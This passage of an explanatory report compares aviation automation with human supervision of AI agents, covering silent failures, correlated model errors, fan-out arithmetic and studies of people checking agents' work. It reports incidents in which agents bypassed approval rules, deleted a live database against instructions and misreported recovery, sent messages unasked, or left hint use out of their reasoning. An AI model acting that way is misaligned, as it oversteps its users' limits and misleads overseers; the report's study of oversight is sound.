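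Most of the detailed rules are still drafts. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first AI regulations, for systems that assist people or work with them. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Today's agents typically depend on both. In September 2026, EASA had yet to respond to public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Its draft guidance from June does cover reinforcement learning and operations where the human user is "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, initially limited to levels C and D, was due in mid-2026, but EUROCAE, one of the two bodies writing it, lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31.

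### Five differences

| Question | Certified flight automation | Learned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers list the failures beforehand? | Largely, and regulators expect them to | Only in broad categories |
| Do failures raise an alarm? | Often, if engineers foresaw them | Often not, because wrong work can look finished |
| Does difficulty for a person predict failure? | Not reliably, but documented limits help | On average, with strange exceptions |
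| Does the same input give the same behaviour? | Yes, by design | Often not |
| Do copies fail together? | Yes, if they share a software fault | Often, and different models can too |

### Listing failures beforehand

Before an aircraft enters service, engineers work out how each part of its systems could fail and what would happen next. The FAA warns in its roadmap that this is hard for a learned system because its abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

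Engineers also can't rely on test coverage to judge how thoroughly they have tested a neural network. In ordinary software, coverage measures how many of the program's branches the tests have run. If no test has run the branch for a low battery, engineers know to test it next. But every input passes through the whole of a neural network to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage, which makes the figure meaningless.

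Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices to see which would still work for military AI agents. The established methods work only if the range of behaviours is narrow enough for a sample to represent the rest. That range is much wider for an agent that chooses its own tools and sources of information.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Kiro had inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. Someone could have tested Kiro on thousands of bugs without giving it those access rights.

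Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 failure modes. They then checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing categories. So the broad kinds of failure may be fairly stable. But a supervisor can't work out which of an agent's next hundred actions to worry about from a category such as "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what its user meant to delegate.

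### Silent failure

A silent failure raises no alarm and looks like normal work. For example, an agent can write a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Aircraft also have silent failures, but engineers know roughly how a battery should behave, so they can catch a faulty battery sensor with a second measurement. It is harder to define a normal range for a legal summary or a new piece of software.

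When agents write code, automated tests catch some of these errors. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but reviewers found none of the work they examined ready to use as it was. Most of the problems were missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code rather than dangerous failures. Models have improved greatly since then, but passing a test is still evidence only about what the test measures.

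People do not reliably catch what the tests miss. Yuvraj Virk and Dongyu Liu found that non-programmers often overlooked critical flaws in data analyses coded by an AI, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes. Incident records can't measure how common silent failures are, because people can't report failures they haven't noticed. Wang and colleagues did find cases in which supervision lapsed while the agent still seemed to be working as expected, which resembles the complacency that aviation researchers have measured.

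### Tasks that are easy for people

A manager can usually guess which parts of a job a colleague will find hard, but it is harder to guess this for a machine. Even a conventional autopilot can land in fog too thick for a pilot, then do something baffling because of a setting the pilot would have thought unimportant. Its makers can at least document such limits. Wisk, for example, expects its aircraft to have operating limits for wind and icing.

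On average, learned agents fail more often at tasks that people find harder. METR reported in 2025 that the best models of the time almost always succeeded at software tasks that take a skilled person less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. Those limits have since changed, but a supervisor can still reasonably expect more failures on longer tasks.

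The exceptions are a problem because they give a person no reason to check them. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. A person would ignore a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, but adding it more than doubled the chance that a model would give a wrong answer. The researchers had searched for sentences with this effect, so a random remark would usually do less harm.

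Computer vision can fail in equally odd ways. In tests several years ago, a neural network meant to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. It had trained on pictures of the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a triangular pylon, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. The mistake makes sense in hindsight, but few people would have thought to test for it. One reason the FAA advises against treating AI as a colleague is that a machine doing a person's job may not fail as a person would.

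### Same input, different behaviour

Sources disagree about whether machine learning is inherently unpredictable. EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", while Bezzecchi and colleagues say that their outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". They may have different systems in mind. A small, fixed network such as the one that recommends cruising altitudes can give the same answer to the same input every time. An agent built on a large language model usually doesn't, because the model chooses each word partly at random.

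Turning off the random choice may not make a model's answers repeatable. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with it off and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in groups of varying size, which changed the order of some calculations and therefore how the numbers were rounded. When the researchers made the calculations independent of group size, all 1,000 answers were identical. An agent's runs can still vary for other reasons. A website may have changed since the last run, and because each action affects the next, a tiny early difference can lead to a different series of actions.

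An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts. It might always succeed at eight tasks out of ten and always fail at the other two, so a supervisor could learn which two not to delegate. Or it might succeed at every task 80 per cent of the time. Then the chance of five successes in a row at the same task would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and one success would be a poor guide to the next attempt.

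*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. It measured how consistent the agents were between runs, how well they coped with small changes, how predictable their failures were, and how much harm they could do. Gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models may be more reliable, but higher benchmark scores alone would not show it.

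Longer tasks also seem to make errors less consistent. Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Incoherence is the share of an agent's average squared error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. An agent that always answers 110 has the same average squared error as one that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. The first agent has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. The second has no bias and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 1. In every task and model the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and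 acting.

Inconsistent errors are hard to anticipate, but a supervisor can often expose them by running the task twice and comparing the results. This check won't reveal an error if the agent gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model can share a consistent error, just as identical air taxis can share a programming fault. Aircraft designers partly protect against this by using different designs for the same job. The Airbus A320, for instance, has two types of flight control computer with different hardware and software. But different designs can still fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

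Language models have a similar problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Some extra agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the researchers also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

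Having one model check another catches fewer mistakes when their errors are correlated. If an agent makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its work and the checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, 0.5 per cent of the work contains an undetected mistake. If the checker instead misses half of the mistakes because it shares the agent's blind spots, and a tenth of the rest, the figure rises to 2.75 per cent.

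A silent failure shared by several agents is harder to notice than what happened in the San Francisco blackout. Waymo's cars asked for help at the same time, so its staff could see the surge. If six agents misread the same instruction in the same way, none of them asks for help. Their supervisor sees six matching results and may take the agreement as a sign that they are right.

### When an agent acts unasked

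*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied how 20 computer science students reacted to OpenClaw, an agent that can write files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used a comparable agent. Each student gave it five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, and checking that an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

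Some students were surprised when OpenClaw wrote files or sent emails without warning. Trust fell most sharply in the email task, to an average of 3.10, and the wish for the agent to ask first was strongest there, at 4.65. The assignment check had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. Students could verify its result, but they could not take back a sent email. They felt what the researchers call "delegation regret" when the agent acted without a preview, even if they rated the result a success.

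The email task involved sending a message, so the students were objecting mainly to not being able to see it first. It was also the only task that involved contacting anyone, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of an irreversible action from the awkwardness of emailing a professor. The experiment also measured how students felt about one agent, not whether they would have noticed the same behaviour while watching six.

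Pochampally and colleagues compare these reactions with the automation surprises that Sarter and Woods documented in pilots. In both cases, the machine may do its job correctly and still surprise its user. But the causes can differ. A mode error involves a written rule, so a pilot who knew the rule and saw the mode label could have predicted the result. OpenClaw's users have no such rule to rely on, because no manual lists everything it might do when someone asks it to contact a professor.

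True mode errors can also happen with agents. Many agents have one setting in which they ask before acting and another in which they act without asking. A user who thinks the first is active might type "clear out this folder", expecting a list of files to approve, and lose the files instead. A clearer display of the setting would help with that mistake, but it would not show whether an agent will draft a message or send it if the same setting allows both. An agent may also pursue an aim its user did not set, which is not a mode error.

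### Fan-out for AI agents

Silent failures can greatly reduce the number of agents one person can handle. The fan-out formula divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one. As an illustration, suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention:

FO = 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6.

Now suppose the agent sometimes fails silently, and the supervisor can find these failures only by spending another ten minutes checking the work:

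FO = 20 ÷ (4 + 10) + 1 ≈ 2.4.

The supervisor has to check the good work too, because it looks the same as the bad. If one result in 20 contained a silent failure and each check took 10 minutes, the supervisor would spend an average of 200 minutes checking for each failure found.

Six agents that each need four minutes of the supervisor's time in every 24 would keep the supervisor constantly busy. If utilisation is capped at 70 per cent, the limit NASA's researchers borrowed for air taxis, one person could handle four such agents without the extra checks but only one with them. But nobody has established that the same limit applies to this kind of work.

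Agents that can work alone for longer may not help much, because they also produce more to check. In the next table, whose figures are also illustrative, checking is assumed to take half as long as the agent's work.

| Minutes the agent works alone | Minutes of ordinary attention | Minutes of checking | Fan-out without checking | Fan-out with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2.4 |
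| 60 | 4 | 30 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 240 | 4 | 120 | 61 | 2.9 |

The fan-out with checking stays below three however long the agent works. Its upper limit is 1 + 1/c, where c is checking time as a fraction of the agent's working time, so the limit depends entirely on how quickly people can check the work. A supervisor who checked a random half of the 20-minute results could handle about 3.2 agents but would never look at half of the silent failures.

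Neglect time is also harder to measure for an agent than for a robot. A supervisor can fairly easily tell when a robot has stopped at a wall, but an agent that misunderstands its task after three minutes may look productive for another 17. The supervisor might then record a neglect time of 20 minutes instead of three.

### What makes agents easier to supervise

Agents have some large advantages over aircraft. A supervisor can pause most of them, whereas an aircraft in flight has limited battery and needs somewhere to land. If six agents need help at once, five can often wait an hour or more. Many work on files whose earlier versions are easy to restore. Their software can record every command, so a supervisor can find out what happened. Mistakes in most office or programming tasks don't endanger anyone.

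These advantages depend on how people set up the agent. The same model might edit a copy of a database at one company and the live version at another. Wang and colleagues found that what users can see, stop and undo also depends heavily on how much an agent does before a person is next involved.

Pausing an agent helps only if someone notices the problem in time. It may also leave a job half done, such as a transfer of customer records between systems. Some actions are hard to undo, such as sending a message, making a payment or publishing private data. The 13-hour Kiro outage affected people who had never used the agent, and restoring the service did not recover the time they had lost.

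A complete log can take a long time to read. An agent that acts every five seconds for 20 minutes produces 240 entries, and at three seconds each, a supervisor would need 12 minutes to read them. Reading the log may not reveal why the agent made its choices, either. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average.

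AI agents' mistakes can also have serious consequences. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Commanders could act on a mistaken option before anyone found the error.

Even when people can undo the damage, they may not know it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent reported that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and restored it.

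## How many AI agents do people supervise now, and how well?

Programmers who regularly use several AI coding agents at once typically run about three. They may not supervise these agents well, because people often miss errors even when they check the work of a single agent.

"Supervising six agents" can mean having six agents running, looking at the work of all six, or catching any errors the six make. Suppose a programmer runs six agents that make errors equally often, looks at the work of three, and catches 40 per cent of the errors in that work. She catches 20 per cent of all the errors, the same share as if she had caught every error made by 1.2 agents and ignored the rest.

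### How many agents people run

In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft Research who often ran several coding sessions in parallel, each a separate agent with its own task (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). Eight of the 14 usually had three sessions open, and most worked with two to four. One person could send small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud, but the most anyone else had run at once was eight.

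Most programmers probably run fewer, since the researchers asked for people with extensive experience running more than two sessions. Even these 14 estimated spending slightly more of their coding time with one agent (49 per cent) than with several (45 per cent).

They mostly started extra sessions to use the time spent waiting for an agent to finish. Fan-out is based on the same idea, but its formula treats each vehicle separately, whereas coding agents can interfere with each other's work. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not change the same files or code. One found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

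The programmers also missed stalled agents and requests for input, which they discovered when they switched to the waiting session. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators lost time in the same way. These lapses mainly cause delays, because a waiting agent usually does no damage. An agent that carries on with a wrong answer is more dangerous, and some of the programmers were not checking for such errors. One kept up with his agents by reading their summaries and said, "I'm not looking at code."

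### Keeping up without gaining control

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a program that runs alongside coding agents. It identifies which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a log for each agent, and shows which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, did one set of six small programming tasks with it and another set without it, with 20 minutes for each set.

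| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (self-rated, 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling in control (self-rated, 1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting agents (self-rated, 1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

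Developers completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest. The small rises in the last two rows were not statistically significant, but an experiment with 16 people could be too small to detect a modest improvement.

The split matters because supervising an agent takes more than noticing that it needs help. In terms of the fan-out formula, ParallelPilot shortened the time agents spent waiting unnoticed. It did not clearly help developers judge whether an agent was taking the right approach, or correct one that wasn't. A company that looked only at the number of completed tasks might give each developer more agents, even if developers were no better at correcting them.

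Some developers thought they understood the work less well with ParallelPilot. Tracking the agents by hand had been tedious, but it had reminded them what each one was doing. One described using the program as "giving up my internal representation." Another noticed a tendency to keep going instead of asking follow-up questions.

The experiment did not require anyone to review code. Long and colleagues checked that the completed tasks matched real changes in the programs, but they did not measure how well developers could find errors. Asked which setup made the agents' work easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

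### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people notice an agent's mistakes. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and records its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could watch the agent, take over or try again, but ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The study didn't test people on a single task, so it doesn't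 show whether running three made them miss more errors.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. People recognised only 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so this comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but leaves out the details where the mistakes were.

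For the final study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with the agent's ordinary record and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Average result | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds per answer | 233 | 221 |
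| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, both on right answers that people no longer rejected. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught no more errors.

People who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the display also made people more confident when they were wrong. If the agent mistakenly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement, which the researchers suspect added to the false confidence. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which someone running several agents would have less time to do.

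### Errors that pass the tests

Programmers can test an agent's code, but they still miss many silent failures. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and one coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

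Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Supervisors therefore can't rely on their own doubts to know when to check again.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the compulsory check, but often in a way that could not expose the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 35 cases where the participant did produce evidence of the defect, they did not realise what it meant.

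People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. It still suggests that people supervising more agents in the same amount of time would miss more defects, but the experiment did not test this.

The chance of success ranged from 8 per cent for one defect to 75 per cent for another. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

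Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first half of the experiment to 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. One participant said he had begun to suspect a trap. A supervisor at work may never learn about a missed error, so 28 per cent may be closer to ordinary conditions. Deliberate sabotage doesn't seem any easier to notice, since Long and colleagues cite a study in which most developers missed it.

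*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives a rare count of the errors one person caught while running X-ray experiments with the help of a lead agent and several worker agents. The person caught 12 per cent of the worker agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third.

The agents caught many errors themselves, often by examining code and logs, so these percentages are less alarming than they look. The person was more useful for judging whether a result made physical sense. But a record of corrections leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The worker agents also did more of the analysis after the first experiment, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding an agent.

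### Approving without reading

Many agents stop to ask for permission before they act. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent stops give people more chances to catch a mistake, but only if they read the requests.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. The same users object far more often to the plans that Claude Code proposes, rejecting 39 per cent of them.

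Anthropic also reports an experiment on whether people catch dangerous requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

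Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people did. The testers' own files weren't at risk, and they might have been more careful at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, not the same people over a session. Still, the fall looks like complacency. If complacency depends on the number of requests, someone supervising three agents would develop it three times as fast as someone supervising one.

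People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reported. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal website that summarises the study, users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent of sessions. They also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

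Experienced users may therefore be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests. That could be a better use of their attention, or they could be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The number of interruptions can't show which is true, because it leaves out the times someone should have interrupted and didn't.

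### Mental fatigue

The consultancy BCG and researchers at the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies in January 2026. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) uses “brain fry” to mean mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools. Among people who used AI at work, 14 per cent said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

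Workers who had to oversee AI closely reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload than those who oversaw it less, according to Particle.news' *‘AI Brain Fry’ Emerges*. But people with demanding jobs may both use more AI and be more tired, so the survey can't show that overseeing AI caused the difference.

Fortune (2026) reported that workers felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with four or more. A person's three tools might be a chatbot, a translator and a meeting assistant, while a single coding tool can run eight agents, so this finding doesn't establish a limit of three agents. The workers' ratings of their own productivity may also be unreliable, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people can be confident in work that contains a serious error.

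### What each study measured

| Evidence | Agents or tasks per person | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, interviews | Usually 2 to 4 agents | Agents running |
| Long and colleagues, experiment | 2.3 or 3.3 agents at the busiest moment | Agents running and tasks completed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | 3 tasks at once | Whether the final results were correct |
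| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 1 finished task at a time | Errors caught (13 of 24 with each display) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 1 agent | How people checked, and errors fixed (28 of 71) |
| X-ray experiments | Several agents | Share of worker agents' errors the person detected (12 to 26%) |
| Anthropic, usage data | Not reported | Requests approved, whether or not anyone read them |
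| Anthropic, experiment | Not reported | Dangerous commands refused (13.6%) |
| BCG survey | Number of AI tools | Fatigue and self-rated productivity |

No published study appears to have varied the number of AI agents per person and counted the failures that people missed. Aviation researchers have done comparable experiments with missiles and drones. The studies that varied or recorded the number of AI agents running did not test whether people caught errors, and those that planted errors mostly gave people one piece of work at a time.

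Multiplying the results for one agent would not fill this gap. Someone who catches 39 per cent of the silent defects from one agent might catch the same share from three by spending three times as long, but a far smaller share in the same total time. Nobody has measured how quickly the share falls as a person divides the same time among more agents.

### Does oversight wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to pursue a goal while also following the agent's plan, judging its actions and approving its requests. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting code that passes its tests. They also get less practice at the skills needed to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.

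Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents could make the problem worse, because developers often train them on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds convincing, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later errors harder to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. They also agree that better explanations and logs, which others expect to solve the problem, are necessary, but warn that explanations can create misplaced trust. The final web agent study supports this warning, since its clearer display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

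The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's own reports of struggling to stay engaged and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither is a test of whether people become worse at catching an agent's errors after months of supervising it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did better in the second half, and those who had used agents more did no worse than the rest. These results are evidence against a rapid, inevitable decline, but the experiment was far too short to rule out a slow one.

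### Too much to review

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, puts more emphasis on how much people have to review. It uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can properly review. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex and may eventually stop paying attention. Adding agents increases the amount to review and may scatter the reasons for a decision across several agents' records.

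Even one agent can write more code than a person can keep up with. Long and colleagues quote estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, a person would need at least 35 minutes to read what an agent wrote in ten.

Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can set in unnoticed, long before a failure gets through. Waymo's staff had a visible backlog of requests during the San Francisco blackout, but a person reviewing finished work can hide an overload by reading faster. Suppose a reviewer spends eight hours a day checking 48 results, at ten minutes each. If the number of results doubles, the reviewer can still finish on time by spending five minutes on each. The company would see no backlog, and no harm either if the agents happened to make no serious errors that month.

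Reid and colleagues share many of Mitchell and colleagues' concerns, including the loss of skill over time. If people miss errors mainly because they have too much to review, giving them fewer agents should help quickly. But if long use of agents has eroded their skills, they may keep missing errors even with fewer agents.

### A limit for each kind of task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, approach the question in *Intelligent AI Delegation* through research on human managers. A manager's span of control, the number of workers he or she can manage effectively, varies with the goal, the type of work, and how much the organisation values reliability over cost. Tomašev and colleagues call it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but they do not propose a number.

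On this view, a limit measured on short programming tasks might not hold for contracts or medical records. It might not even hold for other programming tasks, because detection ranged from 8 to 75 per cent in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish tasks by how easily someone can verify and undo the result. One person might safely oversee many agents that draft emails but only one that sends them.

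This position is compatible with the other two, but it makes the limit harder to measure. If attention fades after 50 requests, a test that stops after 20 will overestimate the limit. If skills fade over months, a company would have to repeat the test with the same people.

How much checking is needed depends on the agent as well as the task, and an agent's success rate alone is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but 29.6 per cent of the other's. A person with time to review 30 results a day could therefore oversee about 77 results from the first system or 101 from the second.

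## What would let one person safely supervise more?

One person can supervise more vehicles or agents if each runs longer without help, waits less for attention, or needs less of it. In the earlier example, an air taxi that flies alone for ten minutes, waits a minute and a half and needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of five. Halving the attention time raises the fan-out to six, halving the wait raises it to 6.7, and doubling the time the taxi flies alone raises it to nine. But a higher fan-out is safe only if the supervisor still notices failures.

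| Measure | What it mainly changes | Does it carry over to AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for exceptions, ranked by urgency | Waiting | For stalled agents, but not for silent failures |
| A safe default when nobody answers | Neglect time | Yes, and pausing is usually easier than landing |
| Displays of what the automation will do next | Detection | Partly, because an agent may change its plan |
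| One command for many vehicles | Interaction time | Yes |
| Handing a vehicle to a colleague | Waiting | Yes, usually with less time pressure |
| Digital messages instead of radio calls | Interaction time | Hardly, because agents already use text |

### Alerts ranked by urgency

Pilots in NASA's 2018 trial responded well to alarms but fell behind on tasks that had no alarm, so more alerts should reduce the time that vehicles wait unnoticed. If the alerts are also ranked by urgency, the tasks left waiting are the ones where delay does the least harm. Suppose a late arrival needs two minutes of attention, a passenger's question needs one, and a blocked landing pad needs half a minute. A supervisor who takes them in that order leaves the aircraft about to land waiting for three minutes. Dealing with the pad first removes that wait and delays the other two tasks by only 30 seconds each.

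In eight days of discussions that NASA held in May 2022, six pilots, six air traffic controllers and a dispatcher widely agreed that displays should highlight aircraft needing immediate attention, perhaps with a sound (Wolter and Davikoff, *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*). A drone expert quoted in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) wanted explanations only for critical events, and thought a minor weather alert could be confusing. But NASA lists how to rank multiple alerts as an open issue for multi-aircraft operations.

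A supervisor who sees only exceptions may lose track of everything else. According to Aptima, a panel of regulators at the working group's July 2025 meeting said that people overseeing highly automated aircraft need regular tasks to stay aware of the situation. A company might therefore have the supervisor do a few routine steps, such as confirming each landing, even if software could do them.

Alerts work for AI agents that stop and wait, as the monitoring display for coding agents showed. They don't help when an agent confidently gives a wrong answer. Ranking by the agent's own confidence could even make this worse, because the most confident mistakes would be at the bottom of the list.

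### A safe default when nobody answers

If an air taxi diverts by itself when nobody replies, a slow answer delays the passengers but doesn't endanger them. This lengthens neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention. Airlines and drone operators already plan for lost communications in a similar way. But the same default can cause problems when many vehicles use it at once. Several diverting aircraft can need the same landing pad, and Waymo's waiting cars blocked emergency crews.

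The system should also not take a dangerous action by default. In the drone experiment behind the corrected fan-out formula, the automatic version, which fired unless the participant objected, had the shortest waits (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*). Across all four versions, participants wrongly destroyed eight targets after orders had removed them from the list, seven of them in the busier session. According to the report's summary, these errors were more common with the automatic version, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants who did everything by hand also made them.

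Simple software can enforce a default even when a more complex program is in charge. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM published a standard for it in 2017. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft while a small, separate monitor checks a few limits. If the aircraft is about to cross one, the monitor hands control to a simple backup. For example, the monitor might repeatedly calculate whether the battery has enough charge to reach a landing site, and start a diversion while it still does. Engineers need to verify the monitor and backup thoroughly, but can accept less certainty about the complex controller.

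The US Air Force has used a related idea in its F-16s since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, software takes over and pulls up. The Air Force credits the software with saving more than ten pilots. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) applies the idea to a remote pilot whose commands arrive late. A separate arbiter compares the pilot's commands with those of the onboard collision avoidance system and decides which should have control. None of the simulations produced a near collision, but they don't show how the system would perform in situations that weren't simulated.

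The simple monitoring software can be wrong, as MCAS was when it relied on a single faulty sensor. The monitor needs independent measurements, and the supervisor needs to know when the monitor has taken over.

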